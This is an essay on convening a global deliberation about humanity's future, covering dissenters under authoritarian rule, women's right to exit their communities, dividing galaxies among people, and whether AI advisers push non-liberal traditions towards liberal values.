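The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together a hundred people from around the world to discuss the climate crisis online. Its organizers used a population map to pick a hundred points on the globe, asked a local organization near each to recruit several candidates, then drew a final group that matched the world's population by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. About eighteen of the hundred members of an assembly like this should come from China.

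Members met for 68 hours over eleven weeks. The local organizations helped them get online and often interpreted for them, so people with no English and no computer could take part. This also meant that someone from a member's own community might be listening to everything she said. In an authoritarian state, the local organization needs to stay on good terms with the authorities.

Climate change was a fairly safe subject, since nearly every government says it wants to act on it. A Chinese member could support stronger action without contradicting official policy. No published study seems to have tested whether members from authoritarian countries said the same things in the sessions as they would have anonymously, so the assembly shows that such people can take part but not how candid they were.

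Most large forums on AI have avoided the problem or covered subjects on which it hardly arises. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all democracies. The following year they held another, on AI agents, with nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

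Participants in these forums talked by video in small groups and answered confidential questionnaires, so the Saudis were better protected in the questionnaires than in the discussions. Saudi Arabia was the only Arabic-speaking country in the second forum, so anyone who spoke in Arabic would mostly have been talking to other Saudis. A question such as whether an AI assistant should remember a user's preferences puts nobody in danger, and the results don't show what the same people would have said about a government that used AI to watch them.

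Since 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has run regular *Global Dialogues* on AI with about a thousand people at a time from dozens of countries. Participants write short answers and vote on each other's answers without appearing on camera. This gives them more privacy, but the format is closer to a survey than a discussion, and people who join online panels are not typical of their countries.

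### What protection could achieve

People in authoritarian states seem able to deliberate fairly freely about local services, public spending and technical questions on which their rulers want information or have no firm position. They are much less free to discuss who should rule or, in some countries, religion or the royal family. What they can discuss can change without warning. In Oman, pollution was an ordinary practical issue until a crowd gathered over it. A study of Chinese social media in 2013 by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together.

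A global reflection would include questions on both sides of that boundary. A teacher in Kazanistan could probably say whether she thinks a computer program can suffer. But she might not dare to say whether her own government should control her people's share of space, which may be the most important question in a reflection that could end in lock-in.

Anonymity could help protect a participant from the authorities, but they might still identify her by reading her phone or recruiting someone inside the organization that ran the forum. In 2020 American prosecutors charged a China-based employee of the video company Zoom with shutting down online meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen Square massacre. Anonymity also makes it harder to check that each participant is a real person, so a government could fill the forum with loyal accounts.

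People who have moved abroad can usually speak more openly, and a panel of them could explain what those at home cannot. But they would not represent the home population well, because emigrants often differ from those who stay in wealth, education and politics. Speaking from abroad may not be safe either. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, posted in support of jailed activists, and the Saudi authorities arrested her when she went home on holiday. An appeal court sentenced her to 34 years in prison in 2022. Later rulings cut the term, and she left prison in 2025.

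Choosing participants without the government's approval would prevent the kind of vetting that shapes China's congresses. But the state usually holds the best lists of residents, and without such a list the convener would have to rely on volunteers or online panels. Chinese law also requires foreign organizations to run surveys through licensed local firms. People who agreed to take part might be breaking the law, and the convener would have to tell them so.

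These measures work best together. A convener could ask people the same sensitive question openly and anonymously, and include a harmless question to detect the kind of error that Frye and colleagues found. If a large gap between the open and anonymous answers remained after allowing for that error, it would be a sign that people were hiding their views. Finding the gap would not give participants better information or make their government listen. The convener should not count it as consent if nearly everyone from a closed autocracy agreed in open session that their rulers should decide for them.

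## Women, dissenters and the freedom to leave

Authorities other than the government can also keep people quiet. A woman may say nothing at a public meeting because her husband or her priest is in the room, even in a country with free elections. If her community sends a delegate to a global reflection and the men choose him, including the community may give more power to the people who silence her.

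### Whom inclusion benefits

Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher from New Zealand, raised this problem in her essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999). She was arguing against special rights for cultural minorities in liberal states:

1. Most cultures give men some control over women, and men exercise much of it at home, where outsiders do not see it.
2. The leaders who speak for a minority are mostly older men.
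3. A right given to the group therefore tends to become a power of those men, including a power over women.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka had defended group rights partly by arguing that people need a secure culture for their self-respect. Okin replied that a girl's self-respect also depends on her place within that culture. She thought women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed to support their equality. She also wanted young women to take part in any negotiation about group rights, because older women often help enforce the old rules.

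In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha objects that Okin makes minority cultures look uniform by relying on criminal trials in which defendants blamed their culture for their crimes. He may be right about the trials, but a community where nobody commits such crimes can still let only men choose its delegate.

In *Women and the Law of Peoples* (2002), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that Rawls would treat the same practices differently depending on whether a society is an independent nation or a state within one. Suppose Kazanistan were a province of a liberal federation. Rawls's domestic theory would require it to open high office to people of every faith and to give women equal rights. If it became independent, then under his international theory the federation would have to respect it as it was, even though no woman's life there had changed. A Rawlsian could reply that independence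 changes who may make the law, which is true, but it doesn't weaken a woman's complaint about that law.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, adds that Rawls lets a local tradition shape people's whole lives even though those who reject it cannot leave. She explains in a footnote that he assumes a closed society. She overlooks his requirement that decent peoples help those who want to emigrate.

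Like Tan, she separates justifying a standard from implementing it. She would justify one set of basic entitlements for every person, but would rarely allow anyone to impose them by force, or perhaps even by sanctions, on a state that met some minimal conditions of legitimacy. She thinks people exercise their autonomy when they make their own laws together, and that others should respect this even when the laws are not fully just. Participants in a global reflection could use the same distinction to endorse women's equality without authorizing anyone to enforce it. But they could not keep the two separate under lock-in, because making a standard permanent is one way of implementing it.

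Allen Buchanan charges that Rawls "gives short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities". Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, answers that a people earns respect only if it governs itself, which requires institutions that give a voice to dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged, and rulers who respond to them. On this reading, Kazanistan's claim to toleration depends on how well it treats its dissenters and minorities.

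### What Rawls offers a dissenter

Rawls supports the rights to dissent, to receive a serious reply and to emigrate. Where the oppression of a group, such as women, has violated its members' human rights, he also suggests, as one step, that a majority of the members of the bodies representing the group come from among the victims. In his imaginary Kazanistan, the judges eventually agree that existing norms about women do not fit the people's own idea of the common good.

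Suppose a teacher in Kazanistan wants women to be able to divorce on the same terms as men. If she argues that the Koran supports her, officials have to reply. Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, compares such a dissenter to the Muslim Women's League, an American organization that defends women's equality as an Islamic ideal. But if the teacher says marriage law should not depend on the Koran at all, she is challenging the common good idea. Jenkins, who defends Rawls, accepts that someone in this position can only emigrate.

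The officials might also find a pretext to arrest the teacher. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, a master's thesis, notes that because Rawls's list of human rights omits free expression, a government could censor dissenters, or prosecute them for supposed tax evasion, without clearly violating any right on the list. A few such cases may be enough to frighten everyone else. Shang would call this government a "delinquent state" and let other governments condemn it. Rawls could reply that the government had stopped consulting its members and so was no longer decent. That would defend his idea of decency, but his list of human rights would still omit free expression.

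Special representation might not help her either. Rawls does not say who would choose the women who sit on the representative body. If the rulers did, they could pick the older women Okin had in mind, who approve of the present rules. The provision is for groups whose human rights the society has violated, and the rulers could also deny that an unequal divorce law violates any human rights.

Rawls's protections would therefore be most useful to a moderate reformer with allies among the judges, while someone who disagrees more deeply has to rely on being able to leave.

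### Is freedom to leave nearly enough?

The Malaysian-born political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks it is. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a good society as a sea of islands, each under its own authority, with people free to move between them. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about what justice requires, so no authority should make everyone live by one view of it.
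2. The most important freedom is not having to live against one's conscience.
3. People who may leave a community do not have to live against their conscience.
4. So a community may be as illiberal as it likes, provided its members may leave.

He does not require it to teach children about other ways of life or to pay those who go. His example is the wife of a Malay fisherman, who has never thought of living differently. She did not choose her life, but he counts her as free because nobody makes her act against her conscience. Part of the attraction of this view, according to *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), is that it purports to leave the choice to each member of the group. The state does not have to judge anyone's culture.

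Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that in many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn to put their own interests last. The people with the most reason to leave are therefore often the least able to. This weakens their position even if they want to stay, because leaders listen more carefully to members they might lose.

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar says the right of exit gives women "a cruel zero-sum choice" between accepting all of a group's practices and leaving. One of her examples is Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico. The tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, so it refused to enrol Martinez's daughter Audrey. In 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene.

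Shachar would divide authority between the group and the state. The tribe could decide who was a member, but it would have to offer Audrey something in return, such as an educational loan. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, objects that Audrey would have some money but still be an outsider. He sees a similar problem in Shachar's plan for Jewish divorce in Israel, under which rabbis would decide whether a marriage ended and the state would divide the property. He argues that if divorce cost husbands more, some might refuse to grant it.

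Kukathas is right that a stronger right of exit has a drawback, because somebody has to inspect schools and enforce payments in communities that want neither. But his third step is hard to accept, because a woman who has no money and cannot read may be legally free to leave and still have to live against her conscience.

### What a real right of exit requires

William Galston, an American political theorist, defends wide freedom for illiberal groups but sets conditions on it in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002). Members must know about other ways of life, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be capable of living in at least one of them. Benhabib adds that the state may regulate the formal costs of leaving. Combining these conditions with the objections of Okin and Shachar gives four requirements:

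- *Knowledge*: a person must know that she may leave and have some idea of what life is like elsewhere.
- *Means*: she needs papers, money, and enough education to support herself.
- *Somewhere to go*: another society must admit her. Kukathas himself treats a wider society open to leavers as the most important condition of exit.
- *No ruinous loss*: she must be able to keep enough to live on, and contact with her children.

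In January 2019, Saudi women needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. That month Rahaf Mohammed, an eighteen-year-old Saudi, slipped away from her family on a holiday in Kuwait and flew to Bangkok, where Thai officials planned to send her back. She barricaded herself in a hotel room and appealed for help on Twitter until the UN refugee agency intervened, and Canada took her in. Few women in her position could count on international press attention.

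Rawls considers the objection that a right to emigrate is pointless without a right to enter another country. He answers that many rights, including the right to marry, depend on someone else's cooperation. The comparison is weak, because a woman whom no country will admit remains under the government she wants to escape, which is a more serious harm than remaining single.

The requirement about loss is hard to meet when a community owns everything in common. Hutterites, a Christian group with colonies in western Canada, give up private property. Two men whose colony had expelled them sued for a share of its assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. If the court had ruled for them, the colony could have broken up once enough members left with their shares. Courts also cannot restore a person's relationships with friends and relatives who stop speaking to them after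 they leave.

Making it easier to leave a group also affects the people who stay. Dudek, a Polish legal scholar, asks whether easier exit increases cultural diversity or is a tool of assimilation. It might also slow reform, since the members who leave are often the ones who would have argued for change.

### Leaving a country, a tradition or the deliberation

A dissenter may want to leave her country, her religion or the global reflection without leaving all three. A Kazanistani could emigrate and remain a devout Muslim, or lose her faith and want to stay in the town where she was born. She might be happy with both her country and her religion but want no part in the global reflection.

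| What she leaves | What would make this possible | What may still bind her |
|---|---|---|
| Her country | A passport, money and a state that must admit her | Whatever the reflection decides for all humanity |
| Her tradition | No penalty for apostasy, and secure rights to her property and children | The laws of her country, which may rest on that tradition |
| The deliberation | A way to withdraw, and to stop others from speaking for her | The outcome, unless it exempts those who withdraw |

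Kukathas's theory requires more than one society, so that people who leave one can join another. A settlement that governed all of humanity would create a single society. His theory therefore supports keeping several independent societies, each with a duty to take in people who leave the others.

Physical distance could make even a right to leave unusable. Spinner-Halev thinks people can leave an Indigenous tribe fairly easily because a larger society surrounds it, so they need no visa and can see how outsiders live. If communities settled separate galaxies, a dissenter would have to travel much farther. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light years away. People would have to be able to leave their community before it set out, or each galaxy would need room for those who later changed their minds.

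### Dividing the galaxies

In 2018, MacAskill suggested giving every living person an equal share and letting people trade afterwards. Under this arrangement, it seems dissenters would not need to persuade anyone, though how much it helped them would depend on who held the shares.

Suppose a religious community has 100 members when the division takes place. Each person counts for 1,000 galaxies, so the community's total is 100,000. One woman no longer believes and wants to leave. The community also includes a ten-year-old girl, and another girl will be born there the following year.

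| | If the community holds the shares | If persons hold the shares |
|---|---|---|
| The dissenter leaves with | 0 galaxies | 1,000 |
| The community's members keep | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| The ten-year-old has | A place in the common holding while she stays | 1,000 of her own, if someone protects them |
| The girl born later has | A place in the common holding while she stays | Nothing, unless someone gives her a share |

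Community shares would make leaving as costly as it was for the two Hutterites. They would also give the others a small reason to drive the dissenter out, since their average holding would rise from 1,000 galaxies to about 1,010. Personal shares would protect her much better, but they might not protect the ten-year-old. If her parents could give her galaxies to the community, she would grow up with no more than under community shares. To prevent this, a trustee would have to hold her galaxies until she was an adult.

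Trade creates a similar problem for adults. The elders could ask each member to donate her share at nineteen, as Hutterites give up their property. A woman who agreed and lost her faith at thirty would have no claim to it. Humanity could prevent this by letting people give away no more than half of their shares. The community could then build up a permanent holding of 50,000 galaxies, and anyone who left would still have 500, which ought to be enough. But if the community believed that God wanted all its galaxies left untouched, it would see any settlement of the dissenter's 500 as a desecration.

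The most serious difficulty concerns the girl born later, because almost everyone who ever lives will be in her position. MacAskill's shares go to people already alive, so anyone born afterwards would depend on an owner. An owner could fill a thousand galaxies with people and rule them as he liked. Those people would need rights against him, including a right to leave, and other owners would have to take them in. Humanity would have to agree on these rules before dividing anything, and someone would have to enforce them. In an interview quoted by MichaelA, MacAskill leaves open whether anyone could enforce even the division itself far into the future.

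### The case for leaving groups alone

The best defence of group authority is that the state that would enforce reform may itself have oppressed the group. Spinner-Halev accepts that women in many groups suffer injustice, but thinks Okin, Nussbaum and Shachar too readily assume a benevolent state. A state that has oppressed a group for generations cannot expect its members to believe that it now acts in their interests. Giving them the vote does not solve this, because a small minority can always be outvoted.

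Attempts to rescue people from their own communities have also done great harm. Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to boarding schools meant to replace their languages and beliefs, and a national commission identified at least 3,200 who died there. Spinner-Halev cites similar policies in other countries that were followed by despair and high rates of suicide and unemployment.

Even a mild reform can backfire. Shah Bano, an Indian Muslim, sued her husband for support, and he divorced her after 44 years of marriage. He said Muslim law obliged him to support her for only three months. In 1985 India's Supreme Court ruled that he owed her support until she remarried, offered its own reading of the Koran, and called for one civil code for all Indians. Many Muslims saw this as an attempt by the Hindu majority to absorb them. After huge demonstrations, Parliament passed a law to reverse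 the decision. By contrast, when Egypt's mostly Muslim legislature later made divorce easier for women, some clergy agreed and there was little protest.

Outsiders can also misread a minority's practices. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves to reassure their parents and to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Some French feminists saw only subordination. Parekh takes Okin to mean that minorities should reform themselves before they receive group rights, a condition he considers "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive".

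Immigrant families often change without such a condition. Spinner-Halev cites a study of a Californian high school in which young immigrant women lived under strict rules at home but planned to give their own daughters more freedom. This is encouraging, though it means one generation still grows up without that freedom.

Spinner-Halev would still often permit intervention when a group systematically denies its members physical security or the means of subsistence. Nussbaum came to agree with him in part, accepting that outsiders should not reform Muslim family law in India until Muslims there felt respected.

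His argument is persuasive about reforms that a former oppressor imposes, but much less so as a reason to let a group's leaders speak for everyone in it. Some Muslim women's organizations supported the Shah Bano judgment, and a convener could have heard them without changing any law. Shah Bano publicly renounced the judgment after the protests began. A convener would have needed to talk to her alone to find out whether she had changed her mind or given in to pressure.

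The history of rescue also affects who should hold the ten-year-old's galaxies. An Indigenous community in Canada would have good reason to refuse a trustee from the federal government, but a trustee chosen by the elders might never let the girl claim her share. The community's women could help choose an independent trustee who had no power to take her from her family. The trustee would at least have to tell her, when she came of age, that the galaxies were hers.

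## Whether AI-assisted reflection would assimilate non-liberal traditions

The girl whose galaxies a trustee holds will probably ask an AI system what to do with them when she comes of age. If most of humanity relies on a few American systems for advice, people from Hutterite colonies and Kazanistan may come to think rather like Californians, even if they make the final judgements themselves, as MacAskill wants.

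Studies of current AI systems provide some evidence about whether their advice would move people towards liberal views, but they cannot show whether such a change would be assimilation or learning. Someone who gives up a belief because she has found it mistaken has learned something, but assimilation can also be presented as teaching, as it was in colonial schools.

### Which values the models express

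Early studies gave chatbots the questionnaires that social scientists give to people. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that the more a population differed culturally from the United States, the less a GPT model's answers resembled that population's (correlation −0.70). Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) found that five OpenAI models answered like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to local values for 71–81% of countries. Those models are now out of date, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from the advice it gives.

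*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared AI advice with the values of users' countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from imaginary users in ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey data from the user's country predicted, and the gap for Nigeria was 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, with advice more collectivist than the surveys predicted. The advice about challenging a manager was also more deferential than the surveys predicted.

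The comparison with local values is unreliable because a rating of advice and a rescaled survey answer measure different things. The study also seems to have mislabelled its survey questions. It uses question 71 of the World Values Survey for attitudes to authority and question 75 for gender roles, but in the published questionnaire these appear to be about confidence in the government and in universities. The comparisons between models don't depend on the survey answers. Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned towards individualism almost equally, and Gemini somewhat less.

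In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two defensible courses of action in 225 short scenarios. The models chose the more emancipative or secular option 67% of the time when giving advice, 57% when acting for a user, and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max and most of the Russian models leaned the same way as the American ones. But the emancipative or secular option came second in about nine out of ten scenarios, so a model that tended to pick the second option would look more liberal than it was. The scores also don't show what people in Moscow or Beijing would have chosen.

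Despite these flaws, it seems fairly likely that today's models lean liberal on family life, and less likely that they do on work.

### Writing with AI

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

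The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the movement was towards the American style, with an effect size of 0.22 when only the Indians used AI and 0.12 when only the Americans did. A classifier correctly distinguished Indian emails from American ones 83% of the time when the writers didn't use AI, but only 60% of the time when they did. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another who used AI wrote about lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations".

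*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) challenges this kind of similarity score because it can reflect text length rather than homogenization. The objection probably matters less here, because the four groups wrote essays of similar length and the classifier's results support the same conclusion. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) found a similar effect among Japanese and American participants. AI drafts changed participants' style most when the AI's culture differed from their own.

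These experiments used short writing tasks and did not measure lasting changes in values. An Indian who leaves the goddess out of a paragraph about Diwali may still worship her. Writing this way for years might change how people think about the festival, but nobody has shown that it does.

### How persuasive the models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI system that argued for it. The median chat in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

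AI shifted people's views about 14 points more than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, who had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, shifted them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers shifted them 6.9. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

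AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

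This is better evidence about lasting change than the writing experiments provide, but it only covers the effects of one short conversation on British policy. It doesn't show what thousands of conversations would do to the faith someone grew up in. It also doesn't show that AI favours liberalism, because the models argued for the positions they were given. Kazanistan's government could use the same technique to keep its people orthodox. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

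### An AI mediator

An AI system could also help people with different views write something together. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, published in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether 16-year-olds should have the vote.
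2. The system drafts several statements for the whole group and predicts how each member would rank them.
3. It shows the group the draft that it expects to do best overall.
4. Members criticize the draft, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample replicated the results. Successful statements included dissenting views but respected the majority's position.

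DeepMind has since released the system's code. In 2025 Jigsaw, another part of Google, used a related tool to summarize what nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, wanted for their area. Neither project brought liberal and non-liberal peoples together, and no published study seems to have tested the mediator on a group that includes both.

Such a group might have four Britons and one Kazanistani discussing whether the law should follow scripture. A statement that respected the majority would be secular, perhaps with a sentence about the importance of faith to many families. The Kazanistani might rank it first because she found the other drafts worse, without accepting it in Habermas's sense. If her view then moved towards the group's, the experiment could not show whether the others' reasons had convinced her or she had disliked being the only one who disagreed.

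### Why people might not converge

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that superintelligent advice would bring everyone to the same values. They had already argued that agreement about means may break down as people grow richer. Their doubts about AI advice are different:

- People may choose advisers with different training and personalities.
- They may also choose different methods of reflection. One person might trust her intuitions while another prefers simple theories, and they could end up far apart without either making a mistake.
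- Some will want only limited reflection. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A believer could similarly ask an AI system how to follow the Koran, but never whether to.
- Others won't want to follow where reflection leads. They may regard the person they would become after a million years of thought as a stranger. Explaining that person's conclusions to them might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

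These are good reasons to think people could stay different if they had a real choice of AI adviser. They are less reassuring if nearly everyone uses one of three or four systems with similar leanings. Someone who refuses open-ended reflection may still use AI to write letters and settle quarrels with her children, and could pick up its outlook from that.

### Pressure and reasons

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the Mormon Church's rejection of polygamy in 1890 as their example of outside pressure changing what people believe. In 1887 Congress had dissolved the church as a corporation and ordered the seizure of much of its property. The Supreme Court upheld the law in May 1890, and Wilford Woodruff, the church's president, renounced new plural marriages that September. He later told members that God had shown him what would happen if they continued, including the loss of their temples and the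 imprisonment of their leaders.

The threat would have worked as well for any other demand. If Congress had threatened to seize the temples unless Mormons gave up monogamy, they would have had just as strong a reason to obey, but the threat would not have been evidence that monogamy was wrong. A reason for thinking polygamy wrong, such as its effect on wives, would still have been a reason without the threat.

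But pressure and reasons can be hard to separate. The Book of Mormon forbids plural marriage except when God commands it, and Mormons believe God still gives their leaders revelations. Woodruff could therefore end the practice on grounds his church accepted. His great-grandchildren may have excellent reasons for monogamy, even though pressure explains why they grew up with it.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They argue that records of people's preferences can't show the difference. If a woman starts putting her career before her family, the record looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her colleagues think. Endorsement on reflection is a sensible standard, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because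 the great-grandchildren would endorse their view on reflection too.

### How a tradition corrects itself

Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), a Scottish philosopher, thought people can only reason from within some tradition, but that a tradition can still discover that it is wrong. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he describes what happens when a tradition can no longer answer its own questions by its own methods. He calls this an epistemological crisis. To resolve it, the tradition needs new ideas that:

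1. solve the problems it could not solve before
2. explain why it could not solve them
3. show continuity with the beliefs that have defined it

His main example is Thomas Aquinas, who combined Augustine's theology with Aristotle's philosophy in the thirteenth century. Aristotle was a pagan, and much of his work reached Paris through Muslim and Jewish scholars. Christians therefore learned a great deal from outsiders without giving up their faith.

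MacIntyre also allowed that members of a tradition can have good reason to adopt a rival's view, if they find that, by their own standards, the rival explains their tradition's failures better than they can. So if Kazanistan's theologians become liberals, they may have learned something. But MacIntyre regarded liberalism as another tradition, although many liberals present it as neutral ground. If he is right, an AI adviser that tries to be neutral between all traditions will probably reason from within the liberal one. He also thought that people have to learn a rival tradition as a "second first language" before they can judge it. An adviser that only summarized Islam briefly would not help them do that.

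MacIntyre says too little about who gets to declare a crisis. Okin objected in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that the traditions he admired had excluded women from the arguments that shaped them. Scholars may never notice a problem with a rule that works well for them and badly for their wives.

### Three tests for assimilation

MacIntyre's account suggests one test for telling assimilation from learning, and the evidence about AI suggests two more.

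One possible test for assimilation is whether liberals' views move as readily as non-liberals' do. Suppose 1,000 Kazanistanis and 1,000 Canadians discuss divorce with the same AI adviser for a year, and 300 Kazanistanis move towards the Canadian view while 20 Canadians move the other way. This looks like assimilation, but it could also happen because the Canadians are right, just as we would expect more astrologers to adopt astronomers' views than the reverse.

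A convener could test this by repeating the experiment with the adviser told to argue for the Kazanistani view as skilfully as it can. If 300 Canadians then changed their minds, the adviser largely caused the original imbalance. If only 20 did, the Canadians might have better arguments or might be more stubborn. Liberals who would refuse to take part in the second experiment should not be too confident in the result of the first.

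*Would earlier members recognize the reasons?* Earlier members of a tradition can recognize the reasons for a change without accepting the conclusion. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, several of which Aquinas seems to have held, but the Church made him a saint in 1323. The bishop could still have recognized most of Aquinas's arguments as attempts to understand God and scripture.

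This test is too strict for individuals, because a convert may have learned something that her former community would never recognize. AI also makes the test too easy to pass, because a system that can make 37 claims in a short chat can probably find a verse and a medieval commentary to support any conclusion its owner wants. The reasons would therefore have to survive criticism over some years from other members of the tradition, including members who gained nothing from the change.

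*Could people choose or refuse the adviser?* Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users have authorized from goals that others define for them. Choice matters most for AI that people barely notice. Agarwal and colleagues point out that some web browsers turn on writing suggestions by default, and that users can't tell the model behind them to respect their culture. A person may also be unable to refuse a system her employer requires, or to use one her father forbids.

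The tests give different results for three cases:

| Change | Did the other side move? | Would earlier members recognize the reasons? | Could people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mormons give up polygamy (1890) | No | Partly, though some left to continue the practice | Only at the risk of prison and the loss of church property |
| Catholic bishops accept religious freedom (1965) | Hardly | Disputed | Yes, and 70 voted against |
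| Indian writers adopt American phrasing | A little | The AI gave no reasons | Yes, by typing on |

The Mormon case looks most like assimilation. The Catholic case looks more like learning. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre said that the bishops had contradicted earlier popes, but he and his opponents were arguing about the same papal documents. Liberals hardly moved, so learning does not always require both sides to move equally. The Indian writers could refuse every suggestion and still drifted towards American phrasing without hearing any argument for it. That seems closer to assimilation, though what they lost may have been minor, so freedom to refuse is not enough to prevent it. The second test matters most, provided that the people giving the reasons include those whom the tradition has usually ignored.

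### Advisers trained within a tradition

Communities could avoid a foreign adviser by building their own. Magisterium AI, which a private company launched in 2023, uses Catholic documents to answer questions and cites them. In 2025 the Saudi state-backed company Humain released an Arabic chatbot that it said reflected Islamic values. Such an adviser could help a believer find problems and solutions that her tradition already recognizes. She also would not have to translate her question into secular terms and the answer back.

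Making such an adviser is harder than changing its vocabulary. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, adjusted the internal workings of three open models to move them towards the values of four cultures. The size of the shift varied a great deal, and moving the models along one dimension of values also moved them along another. Similar correlations appear in surveys of people. Engineers trying only to make an adviser more religious might therefore also make it less tolerant of people who live differently.

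Such an adviser could also entrench the tradition's authorities. If Kazanistan's council of scholars picked the texts, it could leave out a reformer like Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, whom Sudan hanged. A woman who asked about divorce would get the council's answer from a machine that was always available and seemed to draw on everything written, and the council might learn that she had asked.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) offer limited evidence for this worry. They gave World Values Survey questions to five older models and had three of the same models judge whether the answers violated human rights. The models whose values were less Western, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2–4% more likely to give answers judged to violate them. Some models agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The difference is small, and no religious community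 had trained any of these models on its own teaching, so the result may be weak evidence of how a carefully built Islamic or Catholic adviser would behave.

The objection is a reason to train advisers on a tradition's disagreements as well as its rulings, rather than to prefer a single global system, since the owners of Western advisers can also choose what those advisers leave out. The Mishnah, the earliest major collection of rabbinic law, records opinions that the majority rejected, and one reason it gives is that a later court may want to rely on them. An Islamic adviser built on this principle would present Taha's argument alongside his critics' replies.

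A believer should also be able to consult an outside adviser without her community finding out, and compare its answers with those of the adviser her community approves. If the two disagreed about divorce, for example, she could ask each to state the other's case until the other accepted the statement as fair. She might still reach the wrong view, and some communities would forbid her to consult an outside adviser. In those communities, a convener could learn little from her use of the approved adviser about whether she agreed with it.

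## Who could legitimately convene the reflection and bind the world

The convener of a global reflection would choose who attends, which questions come first and what counts as agreement. Almost anyone may invite people to a discussion. The organizers of the 1993 Parliament of the World's Religions needed no government's authority to gather religious leaders in Chicago, but they could not have ordered anyone to obey the declaration those leaders signed. A reflection that ended in rules about galaxies or digital minds would need the authority to order people to obey them.

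### A standard for world institutions

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council have a right to rule. An institution with this right may make rules and penalize those who break them. The people subject to them have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has the same kind of reason.

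They set the bar lower than justice, because people disagree too much about what justice requires, and because the world needs working institutions to become more just. Their standard has five criteria:

- *Consent of democratic states*: democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree to the institution, though a few may refuse.
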